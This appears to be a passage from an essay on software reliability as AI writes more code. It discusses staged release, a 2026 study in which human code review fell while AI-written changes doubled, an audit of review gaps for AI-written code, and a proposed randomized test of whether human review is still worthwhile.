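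Prince expected a couple of frightening years followed by safer software, because attackers cannot exploit a fixed flaw. If he is right, AI-driven patching makes risk arrive earlier and shifts it into maintenance, while lowering the total. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has an interest in predicting frightening years, but his reasoning is sound as long as developers fix old flaws faster than they write new ones.

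Staged release can ease the trade-off. An organisation can patch 1% of its machines, wait an hour, and continue if they still work. This would have caught CrowdStrike's error, which crashed computers immediately. It would help less with a fault like AWS's, which appeared only when one process was unusually slow.

### Code review under a doubled workload

AI also increases the number of changes companies make to their own software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling accepted code changes per engineer within a year. By the tenth month, the company had nearly reached the target, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

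He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for general trends, they also looked at coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. The increase was about 50% under the strictest controls, so AI may not account for the whole doubling. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

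The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up corrections.

This is evidence against the fear that a surge in AI-written code would quickly produce many obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence that people can stop reviewing code. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and a fault like Knight Capital's disused trading function can go unnoticed for years. Automated review may have caught what people missed, or the AI may have written changes that needed less checking, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Review also teaches colleagues how the code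 works, which they will need to know when it fails.

Harm can also grow while the rate stays flat. The company reversed about 1.4 times as many changes as before, so its users may have encountered more faults in total even though each change was no riskier. The study is too small to show whether the risk of disasters changed. If one change in 50,000 causes a serious outage, 100,000 changes will cause two on average, but there will be four or more about one time in seven by chance, so a real doubling of the risk could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

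The company had unlimited access to AI tools and enthusiastic management, so other firms may see smaller gains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides a partial comparison using public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which may mean reviewers were paying less attention.

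A company could test whether human review is still worthwhile by giving all its low-risk changes automated review, randomly choosing half for careful human review as well, and counting the faults in each group over the following year. This would measure only ordinary faults, so it would be prudent to keep human review in the meantime for changes to billing, security or the systems that install other changes.
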